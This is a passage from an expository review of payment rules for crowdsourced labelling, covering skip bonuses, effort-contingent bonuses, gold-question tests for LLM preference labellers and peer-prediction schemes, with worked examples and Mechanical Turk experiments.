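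No payment rule can always make a worker tick every answer she thinks possible, because some chances are too small to be worth a tick. The rule does so only if workers' beliefs are coarse, meaning that they give each answer either zero probability or a probability above ρ. Without that assumption, a worker adds answers in order of likelihood as long as each new one makes up more than a fraction ρ of the total probability she has ticked. In the example, "leopard" makes up a third of the total and "jaguar" only a tenth.

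Three experiments on Mechanical Turk tested the rule. Each randomly assigned more than 200 workers to four arrangements. Two of these used the same approval-voting screen, but one paid a fixed bonus and the other paid by the rule. In all three experiments, these two groups differed in how many answers they ticked and how often the right one was among them (p < 0.01). Because the screen was the same, this difference is evidence about the effect of the payment, which the double-or-nothing trial couldn't provide.

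The statistical test counted every answer as a separate observation, although each worker gave many, which probably makes the result look more certain than it is. A difference between the groups also does not show that workers chose the ticks with the highest expected payment. The researchers first gave workers detailed instructions and several worked examples, which an ordinary requester might not do. The researchers also say that workers may need months to understand a new payment rule.

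Allouche, Lang and Yger (2021), in *Truth-tracking via Approval Voting*, later used the same data and gave more weight to workers who had ticked fewer answers. One of their methods splits a worker's vote equally among the answers she ticked, so if she ticked two, each gets half a vote. Methods like this recovered the right answer more often than counting all ticks equally. This fits the theory, in which a worker with few ticks has ruled out more answers, but it would also fit workers who ticked honestly without thinking about money.

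### The labels that go missing

A requester who encourages workers to skip questions gets fewer labels. In a later test on Mechanical Turk, *Millionaire* compared a skip rule with a baseline that had no skip option. Workers under the skip rule labelled 74% of photographs of bridges, 58% of photographs of dogs and 30% of speech clips, compared with 100%, 99.7% and 58% under the baseline. A requester who wanted three labels for each photograph of a dog would have needed about five workers per photograph, and more for the hardest ones, which nearly everyone would skip. Shah and Zhou suggest treating a question that many workers skip as difficult and sending it to an expert.

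Whether skipping saves money overall depends on how much workers differ. Ding and Zhou (2016), in *Crowdsourcing with Unsure Option*, point out that Shah and Zhou leave this question aside. They consider yes-or-no questions with a majority vote, and first imagine a requester who can accept labels only from workers whose accuracy is at least T. Leaving out constant factors, the number of workers she must pay grows with

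1/(2m − 1)² if everyone answers, and 1/(η(2T − 1)²) if only those above T do,

where m is the average accuracy and η is the share of workers above the threshold. Suppose that one worker in five is always right and the others guess, which makes the average accuracy 60%. The first expression is 25, and the second, with a threshold of 100%, is 5. The requester gains a great deal by hearing only from the experts. Now suppose that half the workers are 58% accurate and half are 62% accurate. The average is still 60%, but with a threshold of 62% the second expression rises to about 35, so she would waste money by turning half the workers away.

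Ding and Zhou assume that a skip costs as much as a label. This is too pessimistic for double-or-nothing, because a worker who skips every question in the 80-cent example gets a bonus of only 10 cents. But the requester still has to pay the worker's base payment and find someone else to answer.

### What an answer tells the requester

Under this rule, a requester who accepts the assumption can infer from each answer that the worker's confidence was above T. The inference requires no record of the worker's past performance, and it applies to every question, including the great majority whose right answers nobody knows.

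Suppose the mapping company sets T at two-thirds and three workers choose to answer the same question. If their confidence matches their accuracy and their errors are independent, each is right more than two-thirds of the time, and the majority is right at least 74% of the time. If the company had required the same workers to answer every question, it could have assumed no more than 50% accuracy.

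The gold questions also let the company check the inference. If it is sound and workers' confidence matches their accuracy, they should get more than two-thirds of the gold questions they answer right. If they answered 300 and got only 60% right, bad luck would be an unlikely explanation, and the company should conclude that some of them were overconfident, misunderstood the rule or were not trying to maximise their pay. This check fails if workers can recognise the gold questions.

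The company would need a different rule for preference labels, because double-or-nothing requires questions with one right answer. Liu and colleagues instead pay a single bonus to labellers who pass a test on carefully chosen gold questions. They find that the company's shortfall from the ideal contract shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of gold questions, because a labeller adjusts her care to the test. If her care were fixed, the chance of misjudging her would shrink exponentially with n. Going from 10 gold questions to 40 would remove about 60% of the shortfall. In their experiments on Prolific, well-chosen gold questions were better at revealing how workers were behaving than standard attention checks, which contain an instruction to give a particular answer. Passing such a test is evidence about a labeller's work as a whole, but not about how sure she was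 of any one label.

Even with double-or-nothing, a requester can safely infer more from an answer than from a skip. Shah and Zhou's model includes only the worker's pay, but looking closely at a photograph also takes time. A worker who finds that tiresome may skip questions she could have answered with 90% confidence, so a skip doesn't prove that the question was hard or that she lacked the ability. The effort of answering gives her no reason to answer when her confidence is below T, so the requester can still infer from an answer that her confidence was at least T.

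## Effort: when a bonus improves the work

The double-or-nothing rule treats a worker's confidence as fixed and encourages her to reveal it. But a worker who studies a foggy photograph for ten seconds will usually be right more often than one who glances at it, and studying it takes more effort. To predict whether she will make that effort, a requester needs the version of the rational worker model that subtracts the cost of effort from expected payment.

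### The smallest bonus that pays for care

Suppose a worker can be either careful or careless. The requester pays a base sum whatever she does, and adds a bonus b if her work passes a test. She passes with probability P₁ if she is careful and P₀ if she is careless, and care costs her c. Careful work is then worth base + bP₁ − c to her, and careless work base + bP₀. A payment maximiser will be careful if

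b × (P₁ − P₀) ≥ c

The base payment doesn't affect how much effort a worker chooses to make, because she gets it whether or not she works carefully. In this model, raising it may attract more workers but won't make any of them more careful.

Now suppose workers must get at least four out of five gold questions right to pass, and working carefully costs them 30 cents. A worker with accuracy p passes with probability 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

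| What care does to her accuracy | Passes if careless | Passes if careful | Smallest bonus that works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises it from 50% to 90% | 18.8% | 91.9% | about 41 cents |
| Raises it from 75% to 80% | 63.3% | 73.7% | about $2.87 |

Careful work takes the same effort in both rows, but the bonus in the second row is seven times as large. The worker in that row passes nearly two-thirds of the time without trying, so working carefully raises her chance of earning the bonus by only ten percentage points.

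The mapping company would be unwise to offer the $2.87 bonus. Careful workers with 80% accuracy would earn an average of $2.12 from it on top of the $1.20 base payment, so three of them would cost $9.95 per batch. Their majority vote would be right 89.6% of the time. Five careless workers with 75% accuracy would cost $6.00 without a bonus, and their majority vote would also be right 89.6% of the time if their errors were independent.

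The smallest effective bonus also depends on the pass mark. For the worker whose accuracy rises from 50% to 90%, it is lowest when the pass mark is four out of five. With a pass mark of three, it rises to 61 cents because a coin-flipper passes half the time. With a pass mark of five, it rises to 54 cents because careful workers fail too often. A longer test would help in the harder case, where the worker goes from 75% to 80%. With 50 gold questions and a pass mark of 39, a bonus of 91 cents would be enough, but the company would be paying for as many answers it already knew as new labels.

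### The proofreading experiments

Ho and colleagues tested whether real workers respond to bonuses of this kind. In the proofreading experiment described earlier, each of the 1,000 workers read an article of 500 to 700 words and entered the line number, the misspelled word and the correction for every error she found. The base payment was 50 cents. After workers accepted the task, the researchers randomly assigned them to get no bonus, an unconditional bonus of $1, or a performance-based bonus of $1 for finding 75% of the errors that other workers found. The researchers also promised about half of each group that finding a single error would guarantee the base payment.

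Among workers without that guarantee, the performance-based payment raised the average number of errors found by 1.3 compared with no bonus (p = 0.042), which agrees with the model. The unconditional dollar also raised it by 1.3 (p = 0.036). The model does not predict this, because a worker who gets the money anyway has no reason to read more carefully. The performance-based payment was much cheaper, with average pay of 97 cents per worker instead of $1.50, which implies that about 47% of workers earned the bonus.

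The guarantee lowered the average number of errors found by 1.5 among workers with no bonus and by 1.3 among those with the unconditional $1 bonus. It made no significant difference among those with the performance-based payment. Those workers already had a target, and they could expect approval if they reached it, because Mechanical Turk let requesters pay bonuses only on approved work.

The researchers then varied the size of the bonus and the target with new workers. A bonus of 5 cents had little or no effect. Across bonuses from $0 to $1, an extra dollar was associated with 1.4 more errors found (p = 0.002), but the gains flattened out as the bonus grew. With the bonus fixed at $1, a target of 25% of the errors found by others raised the average number of errors found by 1.1 (p = 0.082), and a target of 75% raised it by 1.2 (p = 0.049). A target of 100% had no clear effect, possibly because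 some workers thought they couldn't reach it.

One more group was offered $1 for finding five errors. Each article contained 20 errors, so the 25% target, a quarter of the errors that other workers found, could never be more than five, and the two targets were almost the same. Yet workers with the five-error target found 1.9 fewer errors than those with the 25% target (p < 0.001), and about 0.8 fewer than those with no bonus. They did not stop reading any earlier, so the reason isn't simply that they quit at the fifth error. Unlike workers with the 25% target, though, they could tell when they had earned the bonus. Ho and colleagues suggest that requesters can sometimes get better work by setting the target relative to other workers' results, or to gold answers that workers can't see.

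Several of these results are barely statistically significant, even with one-sided tests, although the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The evidence that the bonus improves the work is stronger than any one of these results, because the 75% target produced nearly the same gain in two separate samples and a different task gave a clearer result.

### Tasks that respond to effort

In that task, workers looked at 20 pairs of images and marked each pair as identical or different. The researchers recruited 800 workers in advance and divided them equally into four groups:

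- a base payment of 50 cents
- a base payment of $1.50
- a base payment of 50 cents and a surprise bonus of $1, announced after the worker had accepted the task
- a base payment of 50 cents and a bonus of $1 for getting at least 80% of the pairs right

Ho and colleagues included a surprise bonus to test whether gratitude improves work. Gilchrist, Luca and Malhotra had found in 2014, on a site for longer jobs called oDesk, that workers hired at $3 an hour and then unexpectedly given $4 did better work than workers promised $4 from the start. On tasks that lasted about nine minutes, Ho and colleagues found that workers given a surprise dollar did no better than those promised $1.50, though both groups did better than workers paid 50 cents. Workers with the performance-based payment did better than all three other groups (p < 0.005), so gratitude can't explain their result. A worker who guessed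 at random would reach the 80% target less than 1% of the time, so workers had to look at the task to have a realistic chance of the bonus.

On two other tasks, the same $1 bonus had almost no effect. In one, 220 workers transcribed two images of handwriting. They earned the bonus if they got 90% of the words right in one of the images, but they didn't know which one. In the other, 400 workers transcribed ten short audio clips of speakers with heavy accents, and the researchers tried targets of 80%, 85% and 90% of the words correct.

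| Task | Results without a bonus | Extra quality per extra minute | Effect of the $1 bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofreading | Comparison group | 0.42 errors found | 1.2 to 1.3 more errors found |
| Spotting differences | Comparison group | 0.17 pairs right | Clear improvement |
| Handwriting | 95.2% of words right | No significant gain | No significant effect |
| Accented speech | 75.4% of words right | No significant gain | No significant effect |

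Ho and colleagues call a task *effort-responsive* if a worker can do it better by trying harder. The idea comes from Camerer and Hogarth, who reviewed 74 laboratory studies in 1999 and concluded that performance pay tends to help with tasks where effort improves the result, such as memorising, coding words and solving problems.

In the two failures, P₁ − P₀ was close to zero for different reasons. Most of the handwriting was easy, and workers did it well without a bonus. Even on the harder image, the bonus raised accuracy only from 92.3% to 93.5% (p = 0.055). The accented speech left plenty of room for improvement, but workers apparently couldn't make out the words however hard they listened. With a target of 85%, workers did better than the comparison group on 52 of the 97 words and worse on 44, which is roughly what chance would produce. If effort raises a worker's chance of earning a $1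 bonus from 40% to 42%, it adds 2 cents to the worker's expected payment.

Ho and colleagues recommend that a requester run a small trial at fixed pay before offering bonuses, and plot each worker's time against the quality of her work. If slower workers do no better, a bonus is unlikely to help.

The trial is cheap, but a positive result would be harder to interpret because the trial compares different workers. The slow ones may be better for some other reason, such as taking more pride in their work, so the trial doesn't show how much a hurried worker would improve if she slowed down. Four tasks are also rather few for establishing a rule, although this rule agrees with the laboratory studies.

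### What workers believe about being paid

The effort condition can't explain why unconditional money improved the work or why a guarantee made it worse. Ho and colleagues therefore changed one part of the model. In their version, the worker chooses the quality q that maximises

base × P(approved | q) + bonus × P(bonus earned | q) − c(q)

where both probabilities are her own beliefs. The requester may intend to approve everything, but the worker doesn't know that. Base pay no longer drops out, because she thinks careless work might lose it.

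Suppose a worker for the mapping company believes that careless work has a 20% chance of rejection and careful work has none. With a base payment of $1.20, being careful then raises her expected pay by 24 cents. If care costs her 30 cents, the bonus only has to raise her expected pay by another 6. When care raises her accuracy from 50% to 90% on the four-out-of-five test, a bonus of about 8 cents is enough, compared with 41 cents in the original model. If the company raised the base payment to $1.50, she would have reason to be careful without a bonus. If it guaranteed approval, the bonus would have to be 41 cents again.

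The revised model accounts for the effects of the unconditional dollar and the guarantee. It can also account for the five-error target if workers who heard "25%" thought they would have to find more than five errors. The model also allows for workers who enjoy doing a job well, because c(q) need not rise with quality.

This flexibility is also its weakness, because Ho and colleagues did not measure what workers believed, and a suitable choice of beliefs could fit many patterns of behaviour. Some of the results also have other explanations. A requester who promises to pay for a single error may seem not to care much about the rest, and workers may respond to that without calculating their chance of rejection.

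Hassairi (2016), in *Effort, Wage Premia, and Reservation Wages*, came closer to testing workers' beliefs directly. His model has the same structure, in which workers believe that more effort raises their chance of being paid. Workers on Mechanical Turk tagged sets of five images and marked whether each was suitable for a general audience. The pay for a set varied at random from 5 to 50 cents. The job page also stated an approval rate, which averaged either 56% or 93%. These rates were fictitious, and every worker was paid.

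Higher pay led to more accurate judgements of suitability, as the revised model predicts, but the effect was small. Doubling the pay was associated with at most about 0.06 more correct answers per set of five. The stated approval rate had little effect, and Hassairi suggests that this was because nobody ever had work rejected. Another possible reason is that the rate described all workers, whereas a payment maximiser should respond to how much care improves her own chance of approval. One worker might take more care on seeing a rate of 56%, while another might decide that approval was mostly luck. The experiment therefore doesn't settle how workers' beliefs about approval affect their effort.

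It also found that workers who had accepted only better-paid sets gave more accurate answers. This association was about twice as strong as the one between pay itself and accuracy. A requester who raises pay and sees better labels may simply have attracted different workers. Ho and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning workers to payments at random.

### Earlier experiments that seemed to conflict

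By 2015, studies of whether money improved the quality of online work had produced confusing results. Mason and Watts (2009), in *Financial incentives and the "performance of crowds"*, found that workers who were paid more did more tasks but did not do them better. In one of their comparisons, paying for a completed quota produced better work for less money than paying by the piece.

The original effort condition predicts their main result. They paid a fixed amount for each completed task, and workers could go on to another whenever they liked, so a payment maximiser would do the minimum that would be accepted and move on. The effect of the unconditional dollar in the proofreading experiment still needs explaining. Ho and colleagues argue that earlier studies either used easy tasks, which workers did well even for low pay, or gave extra instructions, as Mason and Watts did, from which workers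 may have learned what standard to meet. Proofreaders who had to guess the standard had more reason to protect a larger payment. This explanation is plausible, but it was worked out after the results were known.

Mason and Watts offered a different explanation, *anchoring*, which is the tendency to judge an amount against the first figure one sees. In their survey after the task, workers at every pay level said that fair pay would have been more than they received, and the better-paid workers named higher figures. If higher pay also raises a worker's idea of what the job is worth, it may not feel generous enough to make her try harder.

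Shaw, Horton and Chen compared fourteen payment and social schemes in 2011 and found little difference in quality. Four of the schemes used performance-based payments, but the bonus was only 3 cents on a base payment of 30 cents. Even if care had raised a worker's chance of the bonus from zero to certainty, it would have earned her only 3 cents more, which is worth 18 seconds to someone who values her time at $6 an hour. The effort condition therefore explains the result without any assumption about workers' beliefs. The result is also consistent with the failure of the 5-cent bonus in the proofreading experiment.

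*The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* (Yin, Chen and Sun, 2013) reports results that are harder to reconcile with the rational worker model. Workers did two tasks in a row, each with a base payment of 1 cent and a bonus of 4, 8, 16 or 32 cents. In one version, they earned the bonus by clicking a moving target more than 400 times in three minutes, and in the other by finding all five differences between two pictures. When the bonus was the same for both tasks, its size had no detectable effect on quality or effort.

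Ho and colleagues point out that every group was offered a bonus, so nobody can tell whether the bonuses helped. They suggest that even the smallest bonus was large compared with the 1-cent base payment and may have drawn as much effort as workers could give. But in both the original and the revised model, a worker compares the bonus with her effort cost, not with her base pay. Four cents for three minutes of clicking is 80 cents an hour. It would be odd if that drew full effort when 5 cents for roughly five minutes of proofreading did almost nothing.

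Changing the bonus between the two tasks did affect the results. When the bonus fell from 32 cents for the first pair of pictures to 4 cents for the second, workers' results worsened by 0.62 differences out of five relative to workers who had 4 cents both times (p < 0.001). When the bonus rose from 4 to 32 cents, results improved by 0.30 differences relative to the same group (p < 0.05). The same pattern appeared in the clicking task.

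A payment maximiser would treat a 4-cent bonus the same way whatever she had been offered before. Yin and colleagues interpret the difference as anchoring, in which the first bonus set a standard by which workers judged the second. Beliefs about approval don't obviously explain the difference, because the standard for approval hadn't changed. The revised model explains most of the disagreement between the early experiments, but it would need a further assumption about how workers judge sums of money to explain this difference.

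The effort condition can understate or overstate the bonus a requester needs to offer. A bonus that satisfies the condition may seem stingy to workers who were offered more the day before, while workers worried about rejection may be careful for much less than the condition requires.

### Workers who can be slightly less careful

The calculations so far have given the worker only two options, but care is usually a matter of degree. Suppose each percentage point of accuracy above 50% costs her three-quarters of a cent, so that reaching 90% still costs 30 cents. With the 41-cent bonus for four out of five, her best choice is about 85%. Compared with working at 90%, her chance of passing falls from 92% to 84% and she loses a little over 3 cents in expected bonus, but she saves more than that in effort. The company therefore gets about 85% accuracy from a bonus meant to secure 90%.

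This kind of adjustment is central to two 2025 studies of people who label data for language models. In the model by Liu and colleagues described earlier, it is why the company's shortfall from the ideal contract shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n).

The simplest case in their proof shows where that expression comes from. Let θ be the labeller's level of care and τ the pass mark for her average score on n gold questions. Her score on each question varies around θ with a standard deviation of 1, so her average has a standard error of 1/√n. A little extra care raises her chance of passing at the rate

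√n × φ(z), where z = √n(θ − τ)

Here φ is the normal bell curve, and z is the number of standard errors by which her care exceeds the pass mark. As n grows, the curve narrows to a tall spike around the pass mark, so extra care improves her chances a great deal near the mark but hardly at all further above it.

She adds care until the marginal cost of more care equals the increase in the expected value of her bonus. At that point φ(z) = k/√n, where k is her marginal cost of care divided by the value she puts on the bonus. Because the bell curve falls steeply, z grows only about as fast as √(log n). Her chance of failing is roughly φ(z)/z, so it shrinks like 1/√(n log n). The company can get more care from her by raising the pass mark, but she will still aim only slightly above it.

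If k is 1, a labeller facing 100 gold questions chooses a margin of 1.66 standard errors and fails 4.8% of the time. With 400 questions, she chooses a smaller absolute margin and fails 2.1% of the time. If she had kept the same level of care, she would have failed only 0.04% of the time, because the failure rate falls exponentially with the length of the test when care is fixed.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, explain how this fits with an earlier result by Frick, Iijima and Ishii, who found exponential improvement. In that earlier work, the worker could choose only from a fixed list of effort levels, such as careful and careless. A long test easily distinguishes levels that are far apart, but 90% accuracy is harder to distinguish from 89%.

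In this model, the company does better by paying in proportion to the gold score than by offering a bonus with a pass mark. The shortfall then shrinks like 1/n, and *How Humans Help LLMs* proves that no contract can achieve a faster rate. Going from 10 gold questions to 40 would remove about 75% of the shortfall, compared with about 60% for the single bonus. Liu and colleagues still see an advantage in the single bonus, because the pass mark gives the company clearer control over how carefully the labeller works.

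### Why this model needs workers who dislike risk

In these models, a failed test costs the company money only because the labeller dislikes risk. She may do the work properly and still miss the bonus through bad luck, so the company has to pay her more on average to accept that risk, and this extra pay creates the shortfall. If she is risk-neutral, hidden effort is not an obstacle, as in Holmström's model, and Liu and colleagues note that a single gold question would then be enough.

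A negative base payment would be nearly absurd with the mapping company's numbers. Suppose one worker can raise her accuracy from 75% to 80% at a cost of 30 cents, and the company tests her on one question. Care raises her chance of getting it right by five percentage points, so the bonus must be $6.00. She will earn it 80% of the time, for an average of $4.80. To keep her total expected pay at $1.50, the company would have to set the base payment at minus $3.30, which means she would pay $3.30 to do the job and lose it if she got the question wrong.

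The result for risk-neutral workers therefore depends on the company being able to charge them, which labelling sites don't allow. Otherwise the company would have to give away the $4.80, and a longer test would save it money even if workers didn't mind risk. Liu and his co-authors include limits on pay in their models, but they assume a range wide enough that the limits don't affect the result. The limit on fines is probably a bigger obstacle than workers' dislike of risk for batches worth a dollar or two, but risk matters more for a lawyer whose project is worth thousands of dollars.

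### Testing care when there is no right answer

Gold questions are hard to find for preferences, so a company might ask an expert to label some of the same comparisons and reward labellers who agree. *How Humans Help LLMs* shows why this works poorly. In its model, a labeller pays attention to a fraction η of the comparisons and flips a coin on the rest. Suppose, as before, that 70% of careful readers would prefer the first of two answers. A fully attentive labeller agrees with the expert 58% of the time, and one who flips a coin on every fifth comparison agrees 56.4% of the time. In three of the paper's four preference datasets, even an ideal test would need roughly 100 to 500 checked labels to judge a labeller reasonably well, and an expert with time to check that many could do much of the labelling herself.

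The researchers propose showing the labeller some comparisons twice and checking whether she gives the same answer. If an attentive labeller repeats her answer 99% of the time, the one who flips a coin on every fifth comparison will repeat hers about 89% of the time. This difference is much easier to detect, and measuring it requires neither an expert nor a known right answer.

But this consistency check depends heavily on the assumption that careless labellers choose at random. A labeller who always picks the longer answer will agree with herself every time without reading either one. If the company pays for consistency, a payment maximiser has a strong incentive to use a shortcut like this. The check can identify tired or distracted labellers, but it is much less suitable as the basis for a bonus.

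Liu and colleagues tried gold questions on Prolific instead. They asked 90 people to choose the safer of two answers in nine comparisons, two of which were gold questions. Workers who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base payment. For the gold questions, the researchers picked comparisons where a reward model, a program trained to predict human preferences, predicted one answer with near certainty. For 45 workers, the gold questions looked like all the others. The other 45 saw the same two comparisons with an added instruction to select a particular answer.

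| Type of gold question | Accuracy on the other seven, if she passed | If she failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like the others | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Contains an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

In both groups, workers who passed did better on the rest of the job. The gap was larger for the disguised questions, as the theory suggests. But with so few workers and only seven ordinary questions each, the four-point difference between the gaps could easily be due to chance. Two gold questions also make a weak test, since a worker flipping a coin would pass a quarter of the time. To measure accuracy, the researchers chose ordinary questions with fairly clear answers, which leaves out the close calls that make preference labels hard to check.

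The experiment shows that gold questions can help a company find its more careful labellers. Because it offered every worker the same bonus, it doesn't show whether the bonus made anybody more careful. To test that, a company would have to offer the bonus to some workers but not others, as Ho and colleagues did with their proofreaders.

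## Payment by agreement with other workers

A requester who has no gold questions, or whose questions have no right answer, can use peer prediction, which pays workers by comparing their answers. This requires stronger assumptions about workers' rationality than gold questions do, because a worker's best answer depends on what she expects other workers to report.

The simplest version is the two-cent matching rule described earlier. *Learning to Incentivize* (Liu and Chen, 2016) studies this rule under the name *output agreement*.

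The rule rewards identical empty answers, and it can also penalize honest ones when one answer is rare. Suppose one photograph in ten shows a bridge, and all workers are honest and 80% accurate. A worker who thinks she sees a bridge is right only 31% of the time, because most photographs show other scenes and some of these are mistaken for bridges. Her colleague has only a 38% chance of also saying "bridge", so she will earn more on average by reporting "not a bridge". When bridges are this rare, matching rewards honesty only if workers are more than 90% accurate.

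The mapping company can fix this by paying more for matches on the rarer answer. If it pays 4 cents for a match on "bridge" and 2 cents for a match on "not a bridge", a worker does best by reporting what she sees, as long as her colleagues are honest too. But the workers could now earn 4 cents on every photograph by all saying "bridge".

### A payment table with three equilibria

Gao, Mao and colleagues, in *Trick or Treat*, tested a rule of this kind on Mechanical Turk in 2014. They explained it to workers as a story about Halloween. A group of children visits a house that is equally likely to be of type A or type B. At a type A house, 20% of the sweets are M&M's (MM) and the rest are gummy bears (GB). At a type B house, 70% are M&M's. Each child secretly receives one sweet. A clown then asks each of them which kind it was, and pays according to the child's claim and that of another child:

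| Her claim | The other child claims MM | The other child claims GB |
|---|---|---|
| MM | $1.50 | $0.10 |
| GB | $0.30 | $1.20 |

A player who receives an M&M can infer that the house is probably type B, so another player has a 59% chance of holding an M&M too. If the others are honest, she expects 92 cents from telling the truth (0.59 × $1.50 + 0.41 × $0.10) and 67 cents from lying. A player with a gummy bear expects 90 cents from telling the truth and 57 cents from lying. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, and it pays 91 cents on average.

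The table has two other simple equilibria. If everyone claims MM whatever they received, each player gets $1.50, and anyone who switches to GB gets 30 cents. If everyone claims GB, each gets $1.20. Both equilibria are uninformative because the clown learns nothing about the sweets.

A better table would not have solved this problem. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites a 2005 proof by Jurca and Faltings that, when two workers answer one question with two possible answers, every rule that makes honesty an equilibrium also has an uninformative equilibrium that pays more. Honesty pays only if matching the other worker's answer earns more than contradicting it. Honest workers sometimes contradict each other, so on average they earn less than two workers who always give the answer that pays more when matched.

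The honest equilibrium is also fragile. If a player holding a gummy bear thinks there is more than about a 21% chance that the clown will compare her with somebody who always claims MM, she should claim MM herself. In a game of three, one player who always claims MM is enough, because the clown will compare her with that player half the time.

### The Halloween experiment

In the main study, 1,988 workers played 861 games. Each worker first read an 11-page tutorial and passed a quiz. They received $1.00 for taking part and a bonus equal to their average payment per round. Groups stayed together for 20 or 30 rounds. Players could not talk to each other, but they could see a tally of the others' claims in earlier rounds. The instructions used neutral words such as "claim" so that workers would not fear rejection for misreporting.

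Gao and colleagues ran five versions, one after another. One used the original table, and another paid $1.50 for any match and 10 cents otherwise. Two versions for four players compared each claim with all three others. One of these paid most for agreeing with exactly two of them, so if everyone gave the same answer, any player could gain by switching. The other kept the equilibria in which everyone gives the same answer but paid very little for them. In the last version, workers played alone for a flat 90 cents a round.

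The researchers could see each player's sweets and claims but not her strategy. A player who receives an M&M and claims MM may be honest, or may claim MM every time. They therefore used a hidden Markov model, a statistical method for inferring unseen states from a sequence of visible actions. Each hidden state was a strategy, described by the probability of claiming MM after receiving an M&M and the probability of claiming it after receiving a gummy bear. The model allowed players to change strategy between rounds. For the original table, the researchers found one strategy with probabilities of 99% and 4%, which is almost always honest, and another with 100% and 99%, which is almost always claiming MM. A simpler method of classifying the games gave nearly identical results.

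| Version | If all are honest | If all give the same answer | What players earned | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original table, 3 players | $0.91 | $1.50 for MM, $1.20 for GB | $1.13 | About 46% of games ended with all claiming MM |
| Equal pay for any match, 3 players | $0.98 | $1.50 | $1.05 | 36% of games ended with all claiming GB |
| Same-answer equilibria removed, 4 players | $0.90 | $0.80 | $0.87 | No game reached honesty |
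| Same-answer equilibria made cheap, 4 players | $0.50 | $0.15 | $0.57 | No game reached honesty |
| Flat pay, 1 player | $0.90 | $0.90 | $0.90 | Two-thirds of players were honest throughout |

Under the original payment table, only 8% of games began with everyone claiming MM. A third of players claimed MM from the start, and another third switched to it. About 15% were honest throughout, but only about 5% of games ended with everyone honest. When every match paid the same, players tended to settle on GB, and several said in the exit survey that they chose it because it was the slightly more common sweet.

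### Did the players maximise their payments?

The two three-player versions give the assumption fairly strong support. Players moved towards better-paid strategies and earned more than they would have by being honest. They also seem to have responded to their own group. If two-thirds of players claimed MM by the end and chose independently, about 30% of three-player games would have been unanimous, but 46% were.

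Some players gave up money to be honest. An honest player whose two partners always claimed MM lost $1.20 whenever she received a gummy bear, or 66 cents a round on average.

In the four-player versions, honesty paid more than everyone giving the same uninformative answer, yet no group settled on it. This is weak evidence against payment maximisation, because the payments gave players little reason to be honest. In the version where the same-answer equilibria paid little, a player with a gummy bear and three honest partners expected 39 cents for telling the truth and 37 cents for claiming MM. If one partner always claimed MM and the other two were honest, the player expected 59 cents for lying and 51 cents for telling the truth. By the end, about a quarter of players were always claiming MM, so a payment maximiser could easily have had good reason to lie.

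In the version without same-answer equilibria, honesty paid 17 cents more than lying if the other players were honest. If the others chose at random, either claim paid 81 cents. More than half of the players used a strategy close to random. Gao and colleagues suggest that the rule may have been too complex for players to settle on a strategy. These results are a problem for a requester who relies on the honest equilibrium, but they don't show that players were indifferent to money.

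The flat-pay version doesn't test the assumption, because the players saw their sweets without any effort and every claim paid 90 cents, so a payment maximiser had no reason to prefer either the truth or a lie. Most players told the truth. A few consistently claimed the sweet they had not received, which earned them nothing extra. This version also removed the other players and the tally of their claims, so the difference in honesty may not be due to the payment alone.

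The experiment made coordination unusually easy. Labellers don't normally work with the same two colleagues for 20 rounds and see a tally of their answers. Shnayder and colleagues mention a 2014 study by Faltings and others in which uninformative equilibria did not appear to be a problem. The questions in that study had many possible answers, which makes it harder for workers to settle on the same one without talking.

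Workers who can talk to each other may also gain by lying together. The usual definition of equilibrium ignores this because it considers only one person changing at a time. If 30% of the players in a larger crowd agree always to claim MM under the original candy table, they expect 96 cents each instead of 91 before seeing their sweets. But a member who has received a gummy bear expects 85 cents, instead of the 90 she would expect without the pact. *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* (2025) draws the same distinction, with an example of peer prediction in which a joint lie succeeds if the group judges it before seeing any information and fails if members judge it after seeing their own.

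### Subtracting the agreement that chance would produce

*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) notes that honesty is typically not the best-paid equilibrium of a peer-prediction rule. If workers drift towards the best-paid equilibrium, as many of the candy players did, the natural remedy is to make the honest equilibrium pay the most.

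Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, achieve this by using several questions at once. For each photograph that two workers share, a worker's score is

R = A − B, with B = h₁h₂ + (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)

A is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they don't. The shares h₁ and h₂ are how often each worker said "bridge" on other photographs that the two did not have in common. B is therefore the agreement expected from two people who answer at those rates without looking at the photograph.

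If both workers always say "not a bridge", A is 1 and B is 1, so they score nothing. Coin-flippers also score zero on average. Now suppose both are careful and 95% accurate, and one photograph in ten shows a bridge. They agree 90.5% of the time. Each says "bridge" 14% of the time, so chance agreement is 75.9%, and the average score is 0.146. In general, workers with accuracy p average

2(2p − 1)² π(1 − π)

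where π is the share of photographs that show bridges. (The formula in the paper omits the 2.) With as many bridges as other scenes, the same two workers would average 0.405.

The company has to convert these scores into money. If a worker values the effort of labelling 50 photographs carefully at 30 cents, each point must be worth about 4.1 cents to cover it. Scores can be negative, but labelling sites don't allow fines. Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest adding one point to every score, but at 4.1 cents a point this would cost the company another $2.06 per batch of 50.

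Empty agreement is still an equilibrium under this rule. When everyone else always says "not a bridge", a worker who looks carefully also scores zero, so she gains nothing by her effort. *Sequential Peer Prediction* (Liu and Chen, 2016) lists two more equilibria, one in which nobody makes an effort and one in which everybody works carefully but reports the opposite of what they see. Reversed reports pay the same as honest ones, but all the empty equilibria pay less. Dasgupta and Ghosh also prove that honesty becomes essentially the only equilibrium if each question has any chance, however small, of being answered by a trustworthy worker. But a very small chance would require very large payments. If only 1% of comparisons were with a careful colleague, working carefully would raise a worker's expected pay by about 0.3 cents per batch, and the company would have to multiply the payments by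 100 to cover her 30 cents of effort.

A more serious problem, which Shnayder and colleagues acknowledge, is that an unintended signal may pay better than the truth if workers can coordinate on it. Suppose half the photographs were taken in sunshine and everyone answers "bridge" for those and only those. They agree every time and chance agreement is 50%, so the score is 0.5 per photograph. This earns $1.03 per batch, compared with 30 cents for honest and careful work. The rule can detect answers that ignore the photograph, but not answers that depend on some irrelevant feature of it.

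### When different answers go together

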